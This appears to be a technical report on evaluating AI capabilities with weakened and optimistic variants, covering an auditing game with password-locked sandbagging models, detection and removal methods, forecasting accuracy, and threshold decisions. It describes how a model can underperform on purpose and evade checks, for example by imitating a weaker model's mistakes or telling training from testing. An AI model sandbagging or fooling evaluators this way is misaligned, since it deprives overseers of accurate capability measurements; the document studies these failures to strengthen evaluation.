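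With training, the blue team classified two of the five correctly, Cedar and Maple, but changed its mind about Oak and got it wrong. It had trained Oak on other kinds of task and seen no improvement on the hacking challenges, which suggested that Oak was not hiding any ability. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking challenge. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

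These results don't provide a detection rate. There was one blue team, and the researchers think it probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confidence. The red team had also designed the models to be hard to classify. In an earlier 40-hour trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign ones.

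### Why imitation defeats comparison with a weaker model

Evaluators often look for sandbagging by comparing the model they are testing with a weaker model they trust. If the tested model makes stranger mistakes than the weaker one, it may be failing on purpose. This comparison failed for Cedar because the red team had trained it to make the weaker model's mistakes.

One question listed several objects, including five trombones and some chairs, and asked how many were musical instruments. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one item, included the chairs by mistake and answered 8. The trusted model also counted each kind of instrument once and answered 6. Cedar's mistake looked like an ordinary failure of a small model, although the red team had not trained it on this test. The blue team found no suspicious behaviour in any of Cedar's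 transcripts.

The comparison also made honest models look suspicious. Yew was functionally the same as the trusted model, but the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated transcript reader accused Baobab partly because it took a science score of 49.9%, so close to half, as a sign of deliberate calibration.

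Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Some irrelevant prompts raised benign models' scores as much as sandbagging models' scores. Cedar improved less than Yew and the trusted model. Benign models also responded to different prompts from one another, so the trusted model's improvement was a poor guide to how much an honest model should improve.

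In a bracket, a model's resemblance to a weaker model is poor evidence that it is weak. A new model that imitated the reference model would meet the benchmark condition in the EU code's "similarly safe or safer" rule, regardless of its real capabilities.

Methods that examine a model's internals did somewhat better. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes' scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also set them off, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict on Cedar. The probes failed validation on Oak.

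After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which might disrupt sandbagging before it damages the underlying skill. On average, the best noisy version scored 9% higher than the original on tasks where the model was sandbagging, and 4% higher where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to show whether any one model was sandbagging. Noise had roughly doubled the scores of models that the researchers had told to underperform, so a method that detects instructed sandbagging may miss sandbagging that was trained in.

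### Checking the transcripts of a real model

Developers also look for sandbagging in models that nobody has deliberately locked. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of two partly trained checkpoints, as well as the final checkpoint and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the tested model had considered these. It also gave a general score for anything unusual or concerning.

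A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the general score was at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. It also examined evaluations on which later checkpoints scored much lower than earlier ones, and found no cause for concern. The system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, also had a section on this subject.

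This check can find a model that writes about holding back or makes an obviously deliberate mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that it could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model doesn't mention. The check might miss a model like Cedar, since people and automated tools both read Cedar's transcripts and found nothing. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 can often tell an evaluation from real use even when it doesn't say so. A model would need this ability to hold back during tests but not in real use, though having it isn't evidence of sandbagging.

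Random sampling is also poor at catching selective sandbagging. If a model held back in every transcript of one evaluation, and that evaluation supplied one in every thousand transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of including no transcripts from that evaluation. Evaluators worried about a particular ability should therefore sample each evaluation separately and read more transcripts from the evaluations that matter most to the decision.

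Evaluators should also test the grader. They could mix transcripts from Cedar with transcripts from an honestly weak model such as Yew, since AISI has published its models. A grader that flags neither model adds no assurance against this kind of sandbagging, and one that flags both is probably reacting to weak performance rather than sandbagging.

### Why removal is easier than detection

The blue team's most successful method was to train the model being tested on one correct solution to a task from the test. For each test, the team chose a task that the model struggled with and had a stronger model, from Anthropic's Claude Opus line, solve it. The team then trained the model being tested repeatedly on that one transcript and measured its score on the whole test.

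One demonstration was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models. Cedar always ended up scoring higher than it did with the password. The researchers trained Oak on the hacking challenges only after the game, and its score rose by 35 points, compared with 13 from the password. The training had therefore added or brought out some ability beyond what the red team had locked.

Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained ten on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

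To detect sandbagging, evaluators have to decide whether a gain came from sandbagging or from ordinary under-elicitation. Under the game's rules, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten points higher with its password on at least one test. If the blue team had accused every model that gained ten points after training, it would have accused Baobab. If it had set a much higher threshold, it would have missed small but real cases of sandbagging.

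Removal doesn't require this judgement, because evaluators can train every model and use the higher score, whatever the reason for the gain. If a benign model improves, its earlier score was too low an estimate of what someone with fine-tuning access could get from it. The improvement makes sandbagging harder to identify, but it also makes the optimistic variant stronger. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training in dangerous-capability evaluations for now.

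They still see a need for detection. Developers would want to know whether a model was withholding abilities on purpose, because that would affect how they respond and how far they trust its other results. Developers also need a way to check whether their elicitation has worked.

Some of the measured gains may be due to luck, because the blue team tested each model after successive rounds of training and kept the round with the largest gain. Evaluators should score the chosen round on fresh tasks before reporting its gain, as they should when picking the best of several checkpoints.

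The main practical obstacle is that the demonstration has to come from the right kind of task. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 at noughts and crosses. But after a reasoning demonstration, Oak gained 7 points on reasoning tasks and none on the hacking challenges.

Correct demonstrations may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Demonstrations from another model can also disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems. Taylor and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning where graders can judge the results reliably. Their evidence comes from two locked models built on the same base model, on tests with clear right answers. Locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself when to hold back.

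### Two arguments for trusting a ceiling

A high score after training doesn't by itself show that the model has no hidden capabilities left. Clymer's essay for Redwood Research gives two arguments evaluators could use to defend a ceiling on what the model can do. The first is that sandbagging is unlikely, so prompting a helpful-only model is enough. The second is that although the model might sandbag at first, training it on the dangerous task has stopped it from doing so.

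The argument that sandbagging is unlikely has three premises:

1. The evaluators have listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, or imitation of how a person would answer.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. The rest, mainly sandbagging aimed at particular tasks, is unlikely.

Helpful-only training is most likely to remove behaviour that appears widely. If the developer includes some dangerous tasks, a general aversion to harm will show up during training and can then be corrected. Sandbagging that affects only a few important tests may never show up. In the auditing game, training against refusals soon brought refusals close to zero, but it did not improve either sandbagging model, and performance on most tests fell. Earlier studies had more success, but they often used training examples much closer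 to the test. A helpful-only version is therefore weak evidence against selective sandbagging.

Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. One is that evaluators might show the model can't work out how to sandbag. He thought the models he was writing about could barely do this kind of reasoning, and not reliably. This has become harder to argue for frontier models. Taylor and colleagues say these models already have many of the prerequisites for sandbagging, including awareness of evaluations and the ability to imitate less capable systems.

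Evaluators might also check whether scores follow the trend from earlier models, or whether the model does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as an honest model usually would. A model that improvises its failures might struggle to fake these patterns, but Cedar could produce believable ones because it copied a real model. Trends also help little with abilities that evaluators can't predict, such as manipulating activations to fool a probe.

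Clymer argues that a model that sandbags on only a few tasks may get odd-looking results on them, while ordinary training is more likely to correct one that sandbags on many. The auditing game partly supports this. The blue team noticed Oak's narrow weakness but couldn't confirm it, while almost any training exposed Cedar's broad one. Before training, though, sandbagging broadly had made Cedar look less suspicious.

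The argument that training removes sandbagging also has three premises:

1. If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it would also sandbag on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

Evaluators can try to meet the condition about training tasks by randomly splitting similar tasks between training and testing. This works poorly when there are few tasks. In Clymer's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one, such as colluding with another model, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and therefore not used in training. If it holds back on two, there is about a 22% chance that both are in the test set.

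A model may be able to tell training from testing by who wrote the text. When it trains on human demonstrations, it predicts someone else's words, but in a test it continues its own. If it can recognise its own writing, it could imitate the demonstrations well and still hold back in the test. Developers could make this harder by mixing passages written by people with passages written by the model in the same demonstration, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

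Training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations or grades are good enough, and human ones may not be if the model is better at the task than the people providing them. A model may also work best in ways that no person would choose. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. An evaluator who trained such an agent to work like a person might make it perform worse and mistake that performance for the best it can do.

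There is good reason to expect training to remove the underperformance it penalises, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model might learn from a few examples, just as models learn to stop refusing. The experiments with password-locked models, including the two in the auditing game, support this. But if a model rarely holds back, correcting it may improve the training result so little that the behaviour survives. Under reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid ever trying a successful strategy, so training would never reward one. Clymer suggests telling the model which strategies to try and checking that it does so.

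*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) show that researchers can train models to resist some forms of elicitation. Evaluators therefore need a separate reason to think that the model they are testing doesn't resist their method.

### What behavioural tests can certify

Both of Clymer's arguments require evidence about the model or its training. Mahran asks what evaluators could conclude from the model's replies alone. His theory describes an agent by its partition, which sorts inputs into groups so that the agent can't tell apart two inputs in the same group. A finer partition has more groups, so the agent draws more distinctions. The evaluator, which may be a person or another model, also has a partition.

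He proves his results with an echo test. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. A model can pass on every input only if it can tell apart all the inputs that the evaluator can. The model may also be able to tell apart inputs that the evaluator can't, but the test can't detect this.

Mahran illustrates the result with 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sees ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. Three models take the test:

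| What the model reads | How it replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning and the answer | Always sends a valid solution with the same answer | Passes all 20 |
| Only the answer | Always sends a valid solution with the same answer | Passes all 20 |
| Only the answer, and mistakes 8 for 3 | Gives the same reply to 8 as to 3 | Fails on at least one of them |

The judge can't tell the first two models apart, although one of them can read the reasoning. A pass therefore shows that the model can at least distinguish the ten answers, but it doesn't set an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

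A judge that treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the model that misreads 8 and clear the one that hides its ability to read the reasoning. The auditing game ended similarly, with the blue team accusing Yew and clearing Cedar. Mahran recommends testing any method for detecting concealment on honestly weak models too, to measure how often it mistakes weakness for sandbagging.

Adding a second judge that reads the reasoning helps only partly. Together, the two judges can distinguish all 20 solutions, so a cooperative model can now prove that it reads the reasoning. This raises the minimum capability the evaluation can establish. But a model that keeps hiding this ability fails on the ten flawed solutions, just as a model without it would, so the evaluation still can't distinguish concealment from inability.

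The same holds for any exact imitation. If a model makes every distinction that a weaker model makes, some way of replying would reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and no behavioural test could tell the two apart if the model replied that way. Mahran therefore holds that a safety case must assume the model's cooperation if it relies on such tests alone to show that an ability is absent.

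Mahran's theorem about undetectable imitation covers a fixed model, so it is consistent with AISI's success with training. Fine-tuning and adding noise both change the model's weights, which in Mahran's terms produces a different agent. The theorem gives evaluators a reason to change the model as well as test it, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular change will expose what the original was hiding.

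The theory depends on several idealised assumptions:

- The model's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier questions.
- The evaluator tests every relevant input. With fewer tests, it might miss the pair that a model confuses.
- The model either can or can't distinguish two inputs, although real models do so with varying reliability.
- The imitation is exact. Mahran proves that a suitable way of replying exists, but not that a model could find it, compute it or choose to use it.

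Random replies weaken the floor, because a model that can't distinguish two inputs might still happen to answer both correctly. The chance of this is at most 1 in 4, or at most 1 in 1,024 if the evaluator tests each input five times and the replies are independent.

Mahran's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs. It also covers only whether a model can tell inputs apart, not whether it can do the tasks they describe. A language model that can copy its prompt word for word would pass the echo test on every input, even if it could not do any of those tasks.

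## Extrapolating from the tested variants to the real system

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model on simulated networks in March. The weakened variant completes 20% of the attacks and the optimistic variant completes 40%. In June, the developer releases a later checkpoint with new tools, and it wants to know whether criminals could use the product to break into hospitals in December. To answer this from the March results, it has to infer three things: that the untested June system falls between the two variants, that success on the simulated networks reflects success against hospitals, and that nobody will have found a much better way to use the model by December. Each inference needs separate evidence. Even a perfectly realistic simulation would not show how an untested checkpoint performs, and an exact score for that checkpoint would go out of date if attackers built better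 tools.

### Inside the bracket on average, outside it on one skill

Evaluators often judge the ordering of variants by their average scores. But a system whose average falls between the two variants can still beat the optimistic one at a particular skill, as in these invented results for three parts of a network intrusion:

| Skill | Weakened variant | Real system | Optimistic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
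| Finding a way in | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Writing the exploit | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Avoiding detection | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 30% | 60% | 70% |

Whether the ceiling holds depends on who is using the model. A novice needs it for all three steps. If the steps succeed independently, the novice completes 18% of attacks with the real system and would complete 34% with the optimistic variant, so the ceiling holds. An experienced group that can get in and cover its tracks without help needs the model only for the exploit. For that group, the real system succeeds 90% of the time, 20 points above the ceiling set by the optimistic variant.

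The more skills a bracket covers, the more likely the real system is to fall outside it on at least one. If the real system had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the optimistic variant's score on each of 20 skills, it would have a 64% chance of doing so on at least one.

Data from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) include a real example. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating of 1284 was between GPT-4 Turbo's 1256 and o1-mini's 1306. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 17%, o1-mini 18% and Claude 33%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Claude solved 20% and the other two 5% and 15%. An evaluator who ordered the models by rating and used o1-mini's scores as a ceiling for Claude's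 would have set the ceiling too low on both tests.

In earlier research, a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. That makes averages fairly predictable but still allows exceptions like Claude's.

Newer models also have uneven skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Evaluators therefore can't use a bracket on coding tasks to bound a model's ability to choose a research direction, and need a separate bracket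 for each skill that the actor lacks.

### When harm peaks at middling ability

Even if a system lies between the variants on every skill, a bound on its capability is a bound on risk only if risk rises with capability. Write R(c) for the risk from a model with capability c. If R never falls as c rises, then

L ≤ C ≤ U implies R(L) ≤ R(C) ≤ R(U)

Deliberate misuse often fits this condition, because a better tool rarely makes a determined attacker less dangerous. Accidents often don't fit it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers, and the harm it fears is the loss of customer records. To cause that harm, the agent has to get far enough to run a destructive command and then misjudge whether the command is safe. In this invented example, the first probability rises with ability and the second falls:

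| System | Gets as far as the command | Misjudges it | Deletes the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened variant | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Real system | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Optimistic variant | 100% | 3% | 3% |

An evaluator who tested only the two variants would measure risks of 2% and 3%, and might conclude that the real system's risk was no more than about 3%, when it is actually four times as high.

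The evaluator can still get a valid ceiling by bounding the two probabilities separately. The real system reaches the command at most 100% of the time and misjudges it at most 50% of the time, so the risk is at most 50%. That ceiling is probably too high to be useful.

Testing a variant of middling ability would tighten the bound on risk. If that variant scored 40% and 30% on the two steps, the risk would be at most 40% × 50%, or 20%, for a weaker system and at most 100% × 30%, or 30%, for a stronger one. The ceiling for the whole range would fall from 50% to 30%. The evaluator would also observe a risk of 12% (40% × 30%) that they had not observed in either of the original tests.

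Misuse can also break the pattern if models become less willing to help as they become more capable, as happened between the smallest and largest released Qwen models.

### From a proxy task to a laboratory

Biology benchmarks measure what a model can answer, while developers' thresholds usually concern what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between the two in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous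 requests.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

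The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of participants completed the core sequence without AI, that interval corresponds to success rates of roughly 5 to 16% with AI.

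People with AI access did tend to get further. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner.

Models of this generation had beaten experts on some biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest they didn't help novices more because the novices couldn't tell when an answer was wrong and didn't know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

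The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, so for a more practised user the results would suffer from under-elicitation.

The trial was also a proxy, though a much closer one than a multiple-choice test. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But they barred participants from studying the subject at home or asking other people for help, and ended the trial after eight weeks, which made success harder. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

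A developer with a newer model could treat the trial as a test of a weakened variant. If the new model helps novices at least as much as the mid-2025 models did, the trial's effect is a floor for the new one. But the interval includes 1, so the floor may be no effect. The upper figure of 2.62 doesn't carry over, because there is no reason to think a newer model is less helpful than an older one. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills are all improving.

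The trial weakens the common inference that if a newer model scores higher on benchmarks, it will increase what novices can do by a similar amount. But the trial doesn't show how wide the gap between benchmarks and practice will be for newer models. For example, a model that corrected the faulty DNA sequences might remove the obstacle that stopped many participants.

### Forecasting with low and high elicitation

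In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would perform about a year later. They made separate forecasts for agents with simple scaffolds and agents with the best public ones, which in effect bracketed future performance. They extrapolated over time, whereas OpenAI extrapolated over the number of attempts, up to 367, to estimate the effect of persistence on gpt-oss.

The method has two steps. The researchers first fitted a straight line that predicts the Elo rating z of the best available model from its release date x:

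z = a·x + b

They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score y from the rating:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p·z + q)))

The researchers estimated the constants a, b, p and q from existing models. They fitted the line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten, and the curve to all the models. Both steps rely only on information that is usually public, unlike the amount of computing power developers use for training.

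To check the method, the researchers compared it with five others on 38 older models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error for frontier models (the root-mean-square error, in percentage points):

| Route from input to benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
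|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a common factor in benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through the common factor worked best, but the researchers used Elo instead because nearly all frontier models had an Elo rating, while many lacked some benchmark scores. The error of 9.5 points probably understates the uncertainty of their forecasts, because some test periods were as short as two months and the six benchmarks did not measure long tasks with tools.

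For the low forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in a scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high forecast, they added the best scores from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The difference in elicitation changed the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years, from January 2028 with simple scaffolds to around March 2026 with the best ones.

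Evaluators who want to allow for later scaffolds might apply Claude's gain to a new model, but the estimate depends on the method. Suppose the new model scores 60% in a simple scaffold. Adding Claude's gain of 29 points gives 89%. Multiplying by the ratio of Claude's scores gives 113%, which is impossible. Adding Claude's change in log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which matches the S-shaped curve, gives 83%. All three calculations assume that the new model benefits from scaffolding as much as Claude did, but it may already do some of what the scaffold added for Claude.

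### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which can stand in for January 2026 scores. RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, uses a scale where 1 is the human expert baseline. The researchers had no well-elicited results for it, so they made only a low forecast.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Best reported score | Outcome |
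|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | Inside |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 16 points above |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | 0.40 above the low forecast |

One of the two complete brackets contained the result. Even this count overstates the brackets' success, because the high forecast was a prediction of the best public score, not an upper limit on it. The forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench.

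A fair test of the low forecasts would need results for late-2025 models in the original simple scaffold. *AI in 2025*, a review from FAR.AI, gives a SWE-bench score of 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If a similarly simple scaffold produced those scores, the low forecast of 54% was 20 points too low.

Cybench is the clearest failure. It has only 40 tasks, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the error. If the true success rate had been 66%, a score of 82% would have been about two standard errors too high. The narrow gap between the two forecasts was a warning, because a weak optimistic variant can produce a narrow gap. Pimpale and colleagues attributed the gap to how little effort anyone had put into eliciting Cybench performance. The "high" scores were therefore not very high, and the researchers fitted the high forecast to a combination of those scores and their own simple-scaffold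 results.

Reasoning models probably added to the error. Most models in the data had improved through larger training runs, and the researchers warned that newer models, which improve more when given extra computation while they work, might progress faster than forecast.

Human forecasters erred in the same directions as the statistical method. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%) and too low for Cybench (62%). Epoch AI suggests that some respondents didn't extrapolate the Cybench trend, and that others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Respondents did much better on RE-Bench, with a median forecast of 1.1.

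The miss on SWE-bench Verified may have more to do with the benchmark than with the models. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that another forecast, of 85% by mid-2025, was also too high, as the best score by then was 74.5%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason scores had reached only 80%, because earlier analyses had found errors in just 5 to 10% of the questions. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions.

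If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The forecast of 87% would have been unreachable, and a score of 80.9% would be close to the maximum. But Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so models seem to pass some of the faulty ones. OpenAI also found that models had seen some problems during training, which could explain how they passed. Pimpale and colleagues had let their curve rise to 100%. Because the true maximum is uncertain, an error of six points isn't good evidence that progress was slower than they expected.

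On RE-Bench, the low forecast was too low partly by design, because it used scores that METR had produced with little elicitation effort. The best result also covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, a year later than agents actually did. The outcome fell inside their 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to have helped a developer much with planning.

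### Why tests lag behind capability

A forecast can at least give warning before a model exists. Tests that set a lower bound on capability tend to give warning late, because evaluators learn that a model has reached a given level only when a test detects it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay.

In their model, danger lies on a single scale, and a system's true level is y_t. Evaluators run tests for different levels and report the highest one at which a test detects the ability. Tests never raise false alarms, so the reported level is always a floor. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the probability that the reported level is no higher than y is

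F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

When sensitivity is k at every level, this becomes exp(−k(y_t − y)), and the average gap between the true and reported levels settles at 1/k. Tests that are four times as sensitive therefore reduce the average gap to a quarter of its size.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the delay with a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. Test sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. If systems advance one unit per time step, the more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the less sensitive tests after 1.5. The less sensitive tests have about an 8% chance of still having missed it when systems reach level 10.

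The results change if evaluators run out of hard tests. Suppose sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The probability of missing the crossing altogether is then

- exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 9%, for the sensitive tests;
- exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%, for the weaker ones.

The average delay for the weaker tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average includes only detected crossings, and the tests now miss many of the crossings they would have detected late. If the threshold lies well above level 6, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

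Evaluators could instead concentrate on very hard tests, but then they would see little of how capabilities approach the threshold and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it.

They think sensitivity is hard to estimate for real evaluations, and they don't expect their assumptions to hold exactly, so the percentages are illustrations. Sandbagging would make matters worse, because the model could reduce sensitivity at exactly the levels that concern the evaluators.

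METR's tests have a similar shortage of hard tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version released in January would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and, as a result, its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can't put a firm upper limit on a model's time horizon without tasks that the model fails.

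Limited staff time also delays measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks its results, warns that measurements may appear some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some models.

### How quickly a bracket goes out of date

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every d days, a horizon of H₀ today grows after t days to

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

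METR's January update gives three doubling times, depending on which models it includes. Starting from a horizon of four hours, they lead to very different predictions:

| Models included | Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.1 hours | 17 hours | 69 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.5 hours | 11 hours | 28 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.5 hours | 7.6 hours | 15 hours |

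The fastest trend gives a horizon about one and a half times as long as the slowest after three months, and nearly five times as long after a year. An evaluator has to decide whether progress since 2024 marks a lasting change or a temporary one, and can't determine that by adding more older models to the series.

Each trend is also uncertain. The 131-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to 4.8- to 10.6-fold growth over a year. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks and test software, mostly by adding longer tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the predicted growth over a year from about 10-fold to 17-fold. The starting point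 can be even less certain. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Each doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of only about 5 minutes in METR's update, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from models passing through this easier range. If so, the 89-day trend would overestimate growth at longer horizons.

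Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports on METR's 11-week investigation of the company. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the improvement since then. The index doesn't measure time horizons, so this rate can't replace any of METR's doubling times.

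Even a reliable trend on test tasks may not hold for real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences between the two that METR acknowledges: in the tests, a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If he is right, those extrapolations overstate what current models can do in ordinary research. They could still be reasonably accurate for tasks with quick, automatic feedback, including some hacking.

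Evaluators can use the doubling times to estimate how long a ceiling will last for a developer's next models. If the ceiling is a horizon of 8 hours, a threshold of 32 hours is two doublings away. A model could reach it in about six months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or in about 13 months if it doubles every 196 days. If evaluators detected the crossing 1.5 doublings late, another four and a half months would have passed at the faster rate, or almost ten at the slower one. By then, the newest model's horizon would be about 90 hours, nearly three times the threshold.

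## Deciding what a bracket supports

After testing both variants, a developer has to decide which safeguards the results require. The procedure below uses four numbers. T is the capability threshold and M is the safety margin in the same units, and the developer should fix both before testing. L⁻ is the lower confidence limit on the weakened variant's score, and U⁺ is the upper confidence limit on the optimistic variant's score.

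### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Condition | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakened variant beats the optimistic one | The gap is too large for chance to explain | There is a fault, and no valid ceiling | Find the fault and repeat the tests |
| Both ends are below the threshold | U⁺ + M < T | The model is below the threshold for the stated actor and budget | Record the assumptions and set a date for retesting |
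| Both ends are above the threshold | L⁻ ≥ T | The model has reached the threshold | Apply the safeguards |
| The threshold is in between | None of the above | The evidence doesn't settle the question | If the ability could do harm, apply the safeguards while gathering evidence |

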